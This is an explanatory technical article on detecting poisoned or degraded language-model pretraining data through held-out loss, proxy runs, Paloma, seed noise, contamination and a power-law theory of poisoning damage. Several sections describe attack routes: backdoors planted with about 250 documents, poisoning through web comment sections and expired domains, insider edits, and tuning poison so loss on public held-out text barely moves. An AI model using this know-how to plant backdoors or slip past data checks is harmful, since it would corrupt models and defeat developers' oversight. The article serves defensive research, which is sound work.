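# Detecting poisoned or degraded pretraining data with held-out loss and small training runs

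## How a language model is trained and where bad data could show

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It gains most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of words of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Developers can't read that much text, so they need measurements to find out whether part of it is corrupt or an attacker has planted something in it. Three measurements could reveal the damage: the model's prediction error on clean text kept out of training, the results of small training runs that test data before a large run uses it, and the test scores that developers plot during the large run.

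### Pretraining

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a toy example from the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". The correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. The training algorithm compares the prediction with that token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable.

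Each update to the model uses a batch of text. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes in detail how the company, which publishes open models and datasets, trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. It trained the model on 11 trillion tokens in batches of about 2.36 million, or about 4.7 million updates. The learning rate sets the size of each update. Hugging Face raised it over the first 2,000 updates, held it constant for most of the run, and lowered it over the last 10%, a phase called the cooldown. During training, a team saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that it can test or return to if something breaks.

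The data mixture is the set of sources a model trains on and the share of tokens each supplies. For most of its training run, SmolLM3's mixture was roughly 75% English web text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics. The data is stored in separate portions called shards, such as a new web crawl or a newly acquired source. A shard tends to have one origin and processing history, so it is the natural unit to check for bad data.

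Developers also change the mixture on purpose. They tend to save their best data for the cooldown because, as Hugging Face notes, late data strongly influences the model's final behavior. For the same reason, bad data that arrives late could do harm out of proportion to its volume. Planned changes also move test scores, so a decline on one test may not come from bad data. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on computers spread across the internet. A cooldown of about 14 billion tokens raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 62.5 to 67.1, but lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 81.4 to 80.6.

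### Loss and perplexity

The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "all" follows in the toy example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If "that" follows, it is 2.53. The average over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before it)

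Perplexity is the exponential of this average, exp(L). A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

A loss of 2.303 nats gives a perplexity of 10.00, and a loss of 2.313 gives 10.10. An increase of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1% whatever the starting point, since exp(0.01) is 1.01005. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use the same relation to express the damage from poisoned text as the relative rise in perplexity, exp(L_poisoned − L_clean) − 1. When the damage is small, this nearly equals the difference in loss. The approximation is inaccurate for large differences, since an increase of 0.5 nats raises perplexity by 65%, not 50%. Loss and perplexity also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, so developers can compare them directly only between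 models that share a tokenizer.

The training algorithm computes the loss on every batch, so a developer gets a training loss curve without extra computation. The curve is a poor way to detect bad data because it is measured on the same text that may be bad. It moves whenever the data becomes easier or harder to predict, whether or not the model has become worse. For example, Hugging Face notes that a model trained on Wikipedia shows a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the next token is easier to guess, but the model is not necessarily more capable.

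The average training loss can easily hide a fault in the data. Suppose, as an invented but realistic example, that one token in a thousand is random gibberish. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a model's expected loss on tokens drawn uniformly at random is at least ln 128,000, or about 11.8 nats. If the remaining text averages 2.3 nats, the gibberish raises the training loss by a little under 0.01 nats. If the mixture also shifts by one percentage point towards a source that is one nat easier to predict, the loss falls by 0.01 nats, so the two changes roughly cancel and the curve looks flat. Repeated boilerplate would be even more misleading, because it lowers the loss and so looks like progress.

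Held-out loss avoids the problem by keeping the text fixed. The developer sets aside some clean text, never trains on it, and measures the loss on it repeatedly, so any change in the loss comes from a change in the model. This works only if the text is clean, and a random sample of the training shards will have the same faults as the rest. The text also has to cover the abilities the developer cares about. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes the further training of an existing model on Indian languages, with a validation set made up mostly of text in those languages. A learning rate of 0.0001 gave the lowest perplexity on that set, but a rate ten times smaller best preserved the model's English benchmark scores. The average perplexity did not show the decline in English.

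### Two kinds of poisoning, and how the text gets in

An attacker may poison training data just to make the model worse. This is indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An attacker may instead plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. One experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German when the trigger appears.

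Indiscriminate poisoning worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text, which held-out loss measures. Halder and colleagues found that clean perplexity rises more with a higher poison rate, the share of training tokens that are poisoned. NIST considers indiscriminate attacks usually detectable through standard performance metrics because they cause a large degradation. That judgement concerns classifiers and an attacker who wants to make them useless. An attacker who wants only to make a rival's language model slightly worse could cause less degradation, which may be harder to detect.

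A backdoor has almost no effect on the loss on clean held-out text, because without the trigger the model continues in English as before. As few as 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant one, and that number hardly grows with the size of the corpus, so the poison makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus. Even a tester who knows the trigger can test too early to see the backdoor clearly. In one test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 4-billion-parameter models trained with a poison rate of 0.1% showed the planted behaviour in an average of 1.1% of attempts straight after pretraining and 16.2% after fine-tuning on example tasks. The results after fine-tuning ranged from 3.9% to 26.0% across three seeds.

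Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, and almost anyone can write on the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach the training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the large public archive of web snapshots, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they planted, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Together, the three rates give 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Other attackers could buy expired web addresses that published datasets still link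 to.

In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed web crawlers text meant to damage AI models. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies.

An attacker can also poison a third-party dataset that developers later train on. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 7.1-trillion-token pretraining mixture built entirely from openly published collections, including web, code and mathematics data from Nvidia. Any bad data in those collections would carry over into the mixture. An insider with write access to the finished data has the easiest task, because that data isn't filtered again before training. NIST recommends ordinary security measures, such as access controls and records of where each dataset came from. Bugs and careless processing also introduce bad data without any attacker.

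### Where a developer can look

Before the large run, a developer can do a proxy run, which is a small training run that stands in for the large one. A data ablation compares runs that differ only in their data, for instance one with a new shard and one without it. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran its main data ablations on the full 3-billion-parameter model but with 50 or 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. Its standard set-up for testing changes to the model's design was smaller, with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, and took about a day and a half on eight H100 processors. The team ran over 100 ablations of all kinds, which used 115,200 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

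In Hugging Face's experience, if something hurts a small model, developers can confidently rule it out for the large run, but good results transfer less reliably. A data shard that harms the small model is therefore probably harmful, but one that passes the test could still be bad.

Even a finding of harm can depend on the settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public web dataset and on a variant with stricter removal of duplicates. At one learning rate the original dataset won on both held-out loss and benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate the stricter variant won. They explain the reversal with a single update. Write η for the learning rate, g for the gradient of the loss on the candidate data, v for the gradient of the held-out loss and H for the curvature of the held-out loss. The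 update then changes the held-out loss by approximately

−η v·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The term v·g measures how far the data pushes the model in a useful direction. The curvature term measures the harm from taking too long a step. It grows with the square of η, so a dataset that ranks above another at a low learning rate can rank below it at a higher one. The proposed remedy is to train proxy models at a learning rate at least thirty times lower than usual, where the curvature term is very small. With this change, the small model's ranking of 23 data recipes had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

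During the run, the developer measures held-out loss at intervals and runs benchmarks on successive checkpoints. These results reflect the actual model and the order in which it received its data, so they can expose faults in the system that shuffles and delivers the text, which a separate test of a shard would miss. By the time a fault appears, however, the model has already trained on the bad data, and the compute used since the fault began may be wasted. Benchmarks can also mislead when the training data contains test questions, a problem called contamination, because a contaminated shard can raise a score without improving the model.

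After the training run, there is time to test the model thoroughly, including after fine-tuning, and to search for triggers. But problems found at this stage are harder to fix. Graf and colleagues point out that repairing a model poisoned in pretraining may require retraining it from scratch.

### Seed noise and the need for a baseline

Suppose a developer trains one small model with a suspect shard and one without it, and the held-out loss is 0.01 nats higher with the shard. Whether that difference is meaningful depends on how much the loss varies between runs on the same data. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so even these runs end at different losses. This variation is called seed noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, compares repeating a run to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of the ruler.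 The spread between its repeat runs was roughly twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss varies between random seeds. Five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, each with different initial weights and data order, had a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats. Changing only the initial weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one run, or about 0.012 nats, so the developer's 0.01-nat gap could easily be chance. The developer would need six runs with the shard and six without for a gap of that size to be at least twice its standard error. These figures come from a small model trained on very little text, and the noise would have to be measured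 again for a different set-up.

Benchmark scores are often noisier than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and found that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds. It still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed, though HellaSwag and perplexity on Wikipedia were relatively stable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 new models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds at each of five sizes. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers. A developer therefore cannot tell from a single bad run whether the data or the seed caused the problem.

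Every check needs a baseline, and some baselines are easier to get than others. For a backdoor with a known trigger, the baseline is close to zero. The clean models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* showed the planted behaviour in 0.0% of attempts at every size and stage. General quality has no baseline near zero, because every model has some loss. Halder and colleagues compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same architecture, token budget and training schedule, at the same point in training.

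Repeating a run of trillions of tokens with new seeds costs too much, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the run's noise from the scatter of scores over its last few checkpoints. The baseline has to come from the run's own earlier loss curve, a previous model at the same token count, or a forecast based on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute. A previous model usually differs in more than its data, and the earlier curve doesn't help if the bad data was there from the first step.

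## Paloma and other clean texts kept out of training

The usefulness of a held-out loss depends on the text it is measured on. Paloma is a public collection of held-out text from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Paloma* because developers usually reported a single perplexity on one undivided body of text and assumed the result would apply to other kinds of text. Much of Paloma's construction suits detecting poisoned data, though AI2 didn't design it for that purpose. Developers have also used it to check a forecast of a large training run's loss.

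### How AI2 built Paloma

Paloma draws on 16 existing datasets, called sources, and divides them into 546 domains of English text and code. Each domain is a part of a source identified by its metadata, such as one Reddit forum, one programming language or Wikipedia's articles on the visual arts. According to AI2's *Dataset Card for Paloma*, seven of the sources are standard training corpora and benchmarks, including several large web crawls and a classic set of Wall Street Journal articles. Five more are finely divided: scientific papers by field, Wikipedia by topic, web pages by site, Reddit by forum and code by language. Another contains tweets in African-American and White-aligned English. The last three come from 4chan, Gab and a group of masculinist forums.

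AI2 took documents from each domain until it reached a target number of tokens, so a small forum contributes about as much text as a large one. Sampling uniformly from each source would have left small domains with only a handful of tokens. Each source also has a validation part, on which a team can measure loss throughout a run, and a test part it can save for the end.

A falling loss on the fringe forums can be as much of a warning as a rising one. AI2 included these forums to measure how far a model has been exposed to their language. If the loss on 4chan posts drops suddenly while the loss on the other domains stays level, similar text has probably entered the training data.

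### Removing the overlap

Most of Paloma's text is also on the public web, so training corpora tend to contain some of it. Before training their own baseline models, Magnusson and colleagues searched the training data for paragraphs that also occur in Paloma and dropped the documents that contained them. Direct comparison would be slow on a large corpus, so they used a Bloom filter, which is a compact table of bits. Several hash functions turn each Paloma paragraph into several positions in the table, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. It then puts every training paragraph through the same functions. If any of the resulting positions holds a 0, the paragraph is not in Paloma. If all of them hold a 1, it probably is. With m bits, n stored paragraphs and k hash functions, the chance of a false match is about

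(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A Bloom filter with 30 bits per paragraph and 20 hash functions would give roughly one false match in two million checks, and each false match would only remove a clean document from the training data.

The filter catches every exact copy of a paragraph, but it misses a copy with one changed word, a translation, or the same text with different line breaks. It also works badly on code, where short lines recur in unrelated programs, so Magnusson and colleagues did not apply it to the code domains. The 100 programming languages make up about 18% of Paloma's 546 domains, so a good average on Paloma depends partly on code that the training data may contain.

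Another method finds copies inside longer passages by searching for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a training corpus, reports such a search through about 62 million documents for text from nine benchmarks. The search found 243 documents that overlapped with 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. *FLUX* calls this rate, about four documents in a million, negligible relative to the corpus. But corpus size is a poor basis for judging the overlap, because the distortion in test scores depends on how much of the test leaked and how often the model saw it. The 322 questions are roughly 2% of MMLU.

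### A clean set has to come from somewhere else

A validation set split off at random from a poisoned corpus contains the same poison, which can make a model trained on that corpus look better than one trained on clean data. As a made-up example, suppose 1% of the tokens in a corpus are random gibberish. A model trained on this corpus has a loss of 2.31 nats on ordinary text, slightly worse than the 2.30 of a model trained on clean data. But it predicts the gibberish about as well as possible, with a loss of 11.8 nats, while the clean model, which wasn't trained on such text, has a loss of 15. On a validation set with 1% gibberish, the poisoned model averages 2.405 nats, about 0.02 better than the clean model's 2.427.

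Held-out loss can miss a fault that the test text shares with the new training data. Using test text collected before the suspect data avoids this problem. Everything in Paloma dates from 2023 or earlier, so it can't contain anything an attacker planted on the web in 2026. It does contain some junk, since several of its sources are web crawls, but a constant amount of junk does little harm when the developer is looking for changes in the loss.

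Storing the held-out files separately from the training data also helps protect them. A bug that garbles training documents would garble held-out files processed by the same system, and an insider who can edit the training shards might be able to edit those files too. A team can keep the held-out files under different permissions and record a checksum, a short code computed from their contents, to detect later changes.

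The text should also stay the same for as long as the developer wants to compare results, because replacing some of the documents midway could change the loss by more than the poison does. However, a public set that stays fixed has more time to leak into training data. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, therefore collect newly published text for each evaluation. Their July 2026 edition has 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, preprints and code. They caution that a recent date doesn't prove that a text is clean. New web text is also less suitable for catching poison because it may come from the same months and sites as the suspect crawl.

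A developer can combine the two approaches by gathering text published after the training data's cut-off, checking it, and keeping it fixed for the whole run alongside an older set such as Paloma. If loss rises on the new text but not on Paloma, Paloma may have leaked into the training data.

*Uncheatable Eval* also offers a way to compare models with different tokenizers, which the loss per token does not allow. It adds up the loss over a whole text, converts it from nats to bits, and divides by the size of the original file:

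compression rate = 100 × (total loss in bits) / (8 × number of bytes)

A rate of 6% means that a perfect encoder using the model's predictions would shrink the text to 6% of its original size, so a lower rate is better. With this measure, a developer can use an older model as a baseline even if it splits text into tokens differently.

### What an average conceals

To get a macro loss, a developer computes the average loss per token in each domain and then takes the plain mean over all D domains:

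L_macro = (1/D) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_D)

Every domain counts equally, however much text it has. An average over all tokens pooled together would instead follow the largest domains.

Weighting domains equally keeps small ones from being ignored, but the average can still hide damage to a single domain. Suppose a poisoned shard raises the loss by 0.1 nats in one of 100 equally weighted domains and leaves the other 99 unchanged. Perplexity in that domain rises by 10.5%, but the macro loss, which is the average across domains, rises by only 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in perplexity. In the small models of *Pre-training under infinite compute*, seed noise alone had a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats, about eight times as much.

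The grouping also changes how much each domain counts. In a mean over Paloma's 546 domains, a rise of 0.1 nats on one Reddit forum raises the average by 0.00018 nats. If the developer averages within each source first and then over the 16 sources, the same rise adds only 0.00006 nats, because the forum is one of 100 in its source and its weight falls to 1/1,600. The Wall Street Journal articles then count as much as all 100 forums together.

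Magnusson and colleagues define their own macro average over perplexities, not losses. The choice matters mainly when a domain changes a lot. If 100 domains all have a perplexity of 10 and one of them climbs to 1,000, the mean loss rises only from 2.30 to 2.35 nats, while the mean perplexity nearly doubles, from 10 to 19.9. The mean perplexity therefore shows one ruined domain more clearly, but a domain that starts with an enormous perplexity can mask changes in all the others.

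Results from *Uncheatable Eval* show how an overall score can hide a large gap in one category. Marin 8B, an openly developed model, has an overall compression rate of 7.16%, slightly worse than the 6.79% of Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly three fifths of that gap comes from encyclopedia articles in languages other than English, where Marin 8B scores 10.45% and Llama 7.45%. The two models are almost level on English fiction, news and physics papers. Nothing here suggests poison, but a developer who looked only at the overall figure would not know where to search for the cause of the gap.

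Watching each domain separately would help, but some domains will trigger alarms by chance. If a team flags any domain more than two standard deviations above its expected loss, it will flag about 12 of the 546 at each evaluation even when nothing is wrong. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at an evaluation to about 5% requires a threshold of about 3.7 standard deviations. If the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.012 nats in each domain, that threshold is about 0.045 nats. The 0.1-nat rise would be well above it, even though it is invisible in the average. Single domains are probably noisier than a whole test set, so the real threshold may well be higher.

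A developer also has to know what loss to expect in each domain, and domains do not improve at the same rate. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three clean corpora, with compute budgets that ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. Instead of fitting the loss on each kind of text alone, they fitted the ratio between two kinds:

G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

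Here F is the compute, γ sets the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. As compute grows, the gap closes if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

Some gaps between types of text narrowed with more compute, while others widened. On one corpus, the loss on science and engineering questions from MMLU fell from 2.45 to 1.56 across the range of compute, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61 and almost caught up. Among regional varieties of English, Canadian text improved relative to American text by 0.3 to 0.5% with each tenfold increase in compute, while Nigerian text fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8% and Sri Lankan text by 0.5 to 0.9%. On one corpus, Singaporean English started behind Nigerian English and later overtook it. The loss on all of these varieties was falling, so the average loss would have fallen smoothly.

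These comparisons are between separate models, not checkpoints of one run, but they make it risky to assume that a lagging domain is damaged. Even a domain whose loss rises may not be damaged, since *Paloma* reports cases where fit worsened with more training. A suspect loss should be compared with a forecast for that domain or with a clean run at the same stage.

Averaging also hides damage inside a single domain. In *Paloma*, about 5% of the distinct strings in the vocabulary accounted for roughly half the loss, because common strings occur so often. Suppose poison ruins a model's knowledge of one drug, and one in 10,000 tokens in the medical text depends on that knowledge. If the loss on those tokens rises from 2 nats to 7, the average loss for the domain rises by only 0.0005 nats.

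Losses on individual tokens hold more information than their average. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and the probabilities it gave to each of 256,000 tokens of validation text. The forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. A conventional formula that converts average loss into accuracy was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. On eight of ten standard benchmarks, a version of the network given only average probabilities forecast less accurately than one given no validation text.

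They did not test poisoned models, so it remains to be shown that token losses would reveal an attack. But the model computes these losses anyway, and storing 256,000 of them takes about a megabyte per checkpoint. A developer who has stored them can subtract one checkpoint's losses from the next's to find the words whose loss rose, which is impossible if only the average was saved.

### A leaked test can hide a decline

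Dilution makes damage look smaller than it is. If the held-out text leaks into training, the damage can be hidden completely, because a model predicts a text better once it has trained on it. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much leaked text this takes. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on filtered web pages and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. One copy contains 5,000 problems, or about 1.4 million tokens. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so a single copy was 0.02% of its data.

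For each number of copies R, they fitted a scaling law to the loss on the MATH solutions:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

As the training compute C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, leaving E(R). This is the irreducible error, the loss that the formula predicts for unlimited compute. Without contamination, it was 3.594 nats. With just one copy of the test set in the training data, almost all the models scored below 3.594. If the formula holds, no amount of extra training on the clean corpus would have brought the loss that low. With 316 copies, the irreducible error itself fell to 0.035.

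The result for a single copy is less dramatic than it sounds, because Schaeffer and colleagues also report that with ten copies or fewer, the losses and accuracy stayed close to those of uncontaminated models. The comparison with unlimited compute also extrapolates far beyond five small model sizes, with only one run for each combination of size and number of copies. Still, a poison detector has to register changes of hundredths of a nat, and even a small effect from a leak can offset those. If bad data raises the loss on a test of mathematical text by 0.03 nats and a leaked copy of the test lowers it by 0.03, the developer sees no change.

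The models had memorised the text and learned no mathematics from it. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to that of the uncontaminated models, which was close to zero. A developer could therefore keep a reworded version of part of the held-out set and measure the loss on both versions. Poison should raise the loss on both, while a leak should lower it mainly on the original wording.

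A leak could also cause a false alarm. When heavily contaminated models trained on more fresh text, their loss on the MATH solutions rose because the leaked copies made up a smaller share of their training data. In a long run, a developer might mistake this rise for damage from the most recent data. The same dilution makes it uncertain how much one leaked copy would matter among trillions of tokens. Leaks do happen in large runs, as the Marin 32B team found with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

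### Private text

The surest way to keep a test out of the training data is never to publish it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded discussion in which its staff described how they trained GPT-4.5, then its largest model. As quoted in Glenn K. Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, they said that exams designed for people lose much of their meaning for a model trained on the whole internet, so the field mainly measures how well a model compresses good held-out text. If that text is too similar to the training data, a change that only improves memorisation will look like a gain in intelligence. The best held-out text they had found was OpenAI's internal code. They joked that a model is "its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds the company's code.

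Private code is less likely to leak into training data because neither web crawlers nor the people who copy, translate and discuss tests online can reach it. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, in August 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI called the set increasingly contaminated and recommended another.

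Keeping the held-out text secret also helps when someone poisons the training data deliberately. An attacker can download Paloma, train a small model on the planned poison, and adjust the poison until the loss on Paloma barely changes. An outsider can't do this with text that only the developer holds, although an insider might.

Private code is only one kind of text, so testing on it would probably miss damage to a model's medical knowledge or its Swahili. Much of it may resemble public code, since programmers reuse libraries and copy examples. It also changes daily unless the team freezes a snapshot. Outsiders cannot check the results. The data behind the loss predictions in OpenAI's GPT-4 report is not public either, as Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* points out. To cover more than code, a developer could commission new text in many fields and languages, which would cost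 little compared with a large training run.

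## Models trained on measured doses of gibberish

Held-out loss can reveal poison only if the poison raises the loss by more than the noise. To measure this increase, Halder and colleagues trained small language models on web text mixed with known doses of gibberish, or of text that switches language, and compared each with a model trained on clean text. The increase roughly followed a power law in the poison rate, and the exponent largely determines the smallest dose a developer could notice.

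### Mixing in the poison

The models had five sizes between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters and followed the design of OLMo, AI2's family of open language models. The clean text came from C4, a public collection of filtered web pages. Each poisoned sequence was a short chat in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger. The reply was random characters in one version and French text in the other. A script inserted these chats at random places between the clean documents until the chats reached a set number of tokens.

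The budget was a fraction of the clean tokens, so the poison rate, ε, came out slightly lower. If the script adds x poisoned tokens for every clean one, the poison rate is

ε = x / (1 + x)

and a budget of 10% gives a poison rate of 9.1%.

Every 500 updates, Halder and colleagues measured the loss of each poisoned model and its clean counterpart on at least 1.6 million tokens of held-out C4 text. Testing both models on the same text removes most of the error from the choice of text, but not seed noise.

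When both models train on the same number of tokens, a poison rate of 1% leaves the poisoned model with 1% less clean text, which raises its loss slightly even if the poison itself does no harm. If, hypothetically, each doubling of clean text lowered the loss by 0.1 nats, removing 1% of the clean text would raise it by about 0.0015 nats and removing 10% would raise it by about 0.015. This part of the increase grows almost in proportion to the poison rate, whatever the poison contains.

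### The fitted law

The damage, Δ, is the relative rise in perplexity over the clean model . Halder and colleagues found that it approximately follows

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln Δ = ln C + a × ln ε

The exponent a is the slope of the line, and C sets its height.

At the end of their planned training budgets, the larger models had a steeper slope and a larger C. The slope also changed during training. It was about 1 early in a run, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models, so the damage depended less and less on the dose. In the larger models, the slope rose above 1.

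At low poison rates, a steeper slope can offset a larger C. In an invented example, a small model has C = 1 and a = 0.8, and a large one has C = 3 and a = 1.3. At a poison rate of 20%, perplexity rises by 28% in the small model and by 37% in the large one. At a rate of 1%, it rises by 2.5% in the small model and by only 0.75% in the large one. A developer who measures the damage in a small proxy model therefore can't tell whether the large model will be damaged more or less without knowing how C and a change with size.

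The comparison between sizes also mixes size with length of training. Halder and colleagues set the number of training tokens with a formula from earlier work on scaling laws:

D = 20 billion × (N / 1.3 billion)^0.37

where N is the number of parameters. The smallest model trained on 8.7 billion tokens, or 64 per parameter, and the 774-million-parameter model on 16.5 billion, or 21 per parameter. For the largest model the formula gives 19.9 billion tokens, but the paper lists 39.9 billion, and the number of updates it lists matches the higher figure. If the listed figures are right, the largest model trained for twice as long as the formula allows. Since the slope drifts with training time, some of the difference between this model and the others may come from the extra training.

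### What the exponent means for detection

Cutting the poison rate tenfold divides the damage by 10^a, which is 100 if a = 2, 10 if a = 1 and about 3 if a = 0.5. The table below shows how quickly the three cases diverge for a hypothetical model whose perplexity rises by 10% at a poison rate of 10%.

| Poison rate | Rise in perplexity if a = 2 | If a = 1 | If a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
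| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.32% |

If δ is the smallest rise that a developer can distinguish from noise, the smallest detectable poison rate is

ε_min = (δ / C)^(1/a)

With δ at 1%, the developer in this example would notice a poison rate of about 3% if a = 2, 1% if a = 1 and 0.1% if a = 0.5. In small runs, δ depends mainly on seed noise. A large run has no matching run on clean data to compare it with, so its δ depends on how accurately the developer can forecast the loss.

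Averaging over more small runs measures the damage more precisely, but the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs. If a = 1, that many runs would lower the smallest detectable poison rate tenfold. If a = 2, they would lower it only about threefold, and a tenfold reduction would take 10,000 times as many runs.

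A high exponent also strengthens the case for testing each shard separately. Suppose 1% of a shard is poison and the shard makes up 1% of the corpus. The poison rate is then 0.01% in the corpus but 1% in a small run on that shard alone. The damage in the small run would be 100 times as large as in a run on the whole corpus if a = 1, and 10,000 times as large if a = 2. Even in the second case, the damage in the small run would be 0.1%, which is below most seed noise.

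### Why a smooth loss gives an exponent of 2

Halder and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a has to be 2. The argument is easiest to follow for a model with a single parameter, θ. Near its lowest point, θ₀, the clean loss is shaped like a bowl:

L_clean(θ) ≈ L_clean(θ₀) + (h/2) × (θ − θ₀)²

where h is the curvature, or how steeply the sides rise. Training on a mixture with a share ε of poison minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

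L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

The poison loss is usually still sloping at θ₀. Call its slope there g. The poison then pushes the parameter away from θ₀ with a force of about εg, and the side of the bowl pushes back with a force of h times the distance moved. The two forces balance at

θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −εg / h

So the parameter moves in proportion to the poison rate. But the bowl is flat at the bottom, and its height grows with the square of the distance from there. Putting the shift into the clean loss gives

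Δ ≈ (h/2) × (εg/h)² = ε²g² / (2h)

With many parameters, h becomes a matrix H of curvatures and g a vector. If G is the curvature of the held-out loss, the result is

Δ ≈ (ε²/2) × gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

The general proof requires the losses to be analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly near the optimum. The shift in the parameters and the damage are then also power series in ε. A power series contains only whole powers, so a term such as ε^1.3 cannot appear. The term in ε vanishes because the loss is flat at the optimum, which usually leaves ε² as the leading term.

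The proof also assumes that clean training has reached the minimum of the training loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there, and that the held-out loss has its minimum at the same point. A real training run stops well before the minimum, where the loss is still sloping. A small step on that slope changes the loss in proportion to the step's length, so the damage at low poison rates grows in proportion to ε and a = 1. Displacing clean text with poison has the same effect. A smooth loss can therefore explain exponents of 1 and 2, but not a fractional exponent that holds down to very low poison rates.

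### Where a fractional exponent could come from

The explanation that Halder and colleagues propose involves rare, extreme examples. Imagine a learning method that caps the influence of any single example at a level τ. A low cap discards some of what the extreme clean examples could teach, which leaves an error of about τ^(−β). A high cap lets each poisoned example do more harm, so the error from poison grows as ε × τ^γ. The best compromise makes the two errors about equal, which happens at

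τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ))

Each error is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). The loss grows with the square of the error, so

a = 2β / (β + γ)

For example, a is 4/3 when β = 2 and γ = 1. If extreme examples matter so little that β is very large, a returns to 2.

They worked this out in full for a simplified regression problem in which each example carries information about only one parameter. A number q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, and the exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

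- With plenty of data, a = 2 − 2/q.
- With only a few examples per parameter, a = q/(q + 2).

For q = 2 these come to 1 and 0.5, and simulations matched both. When data is plentiful, every parameter receives a little poison, diluted by many clean examples. When data is scarce, most parameters receive none, but a single poisoned example can overwhelm the few clean ones for the same parameter.

Given this result, Halder and colleagues don't expect the law they fitted to hold at arbitrarily small poison rates. At a low enough rate, even a large corpus may deliver poison to only a few scattered parameters, and the second exponent would apply. For q = 2, the damage at very low rates would then be greater than the fitted line predicts.

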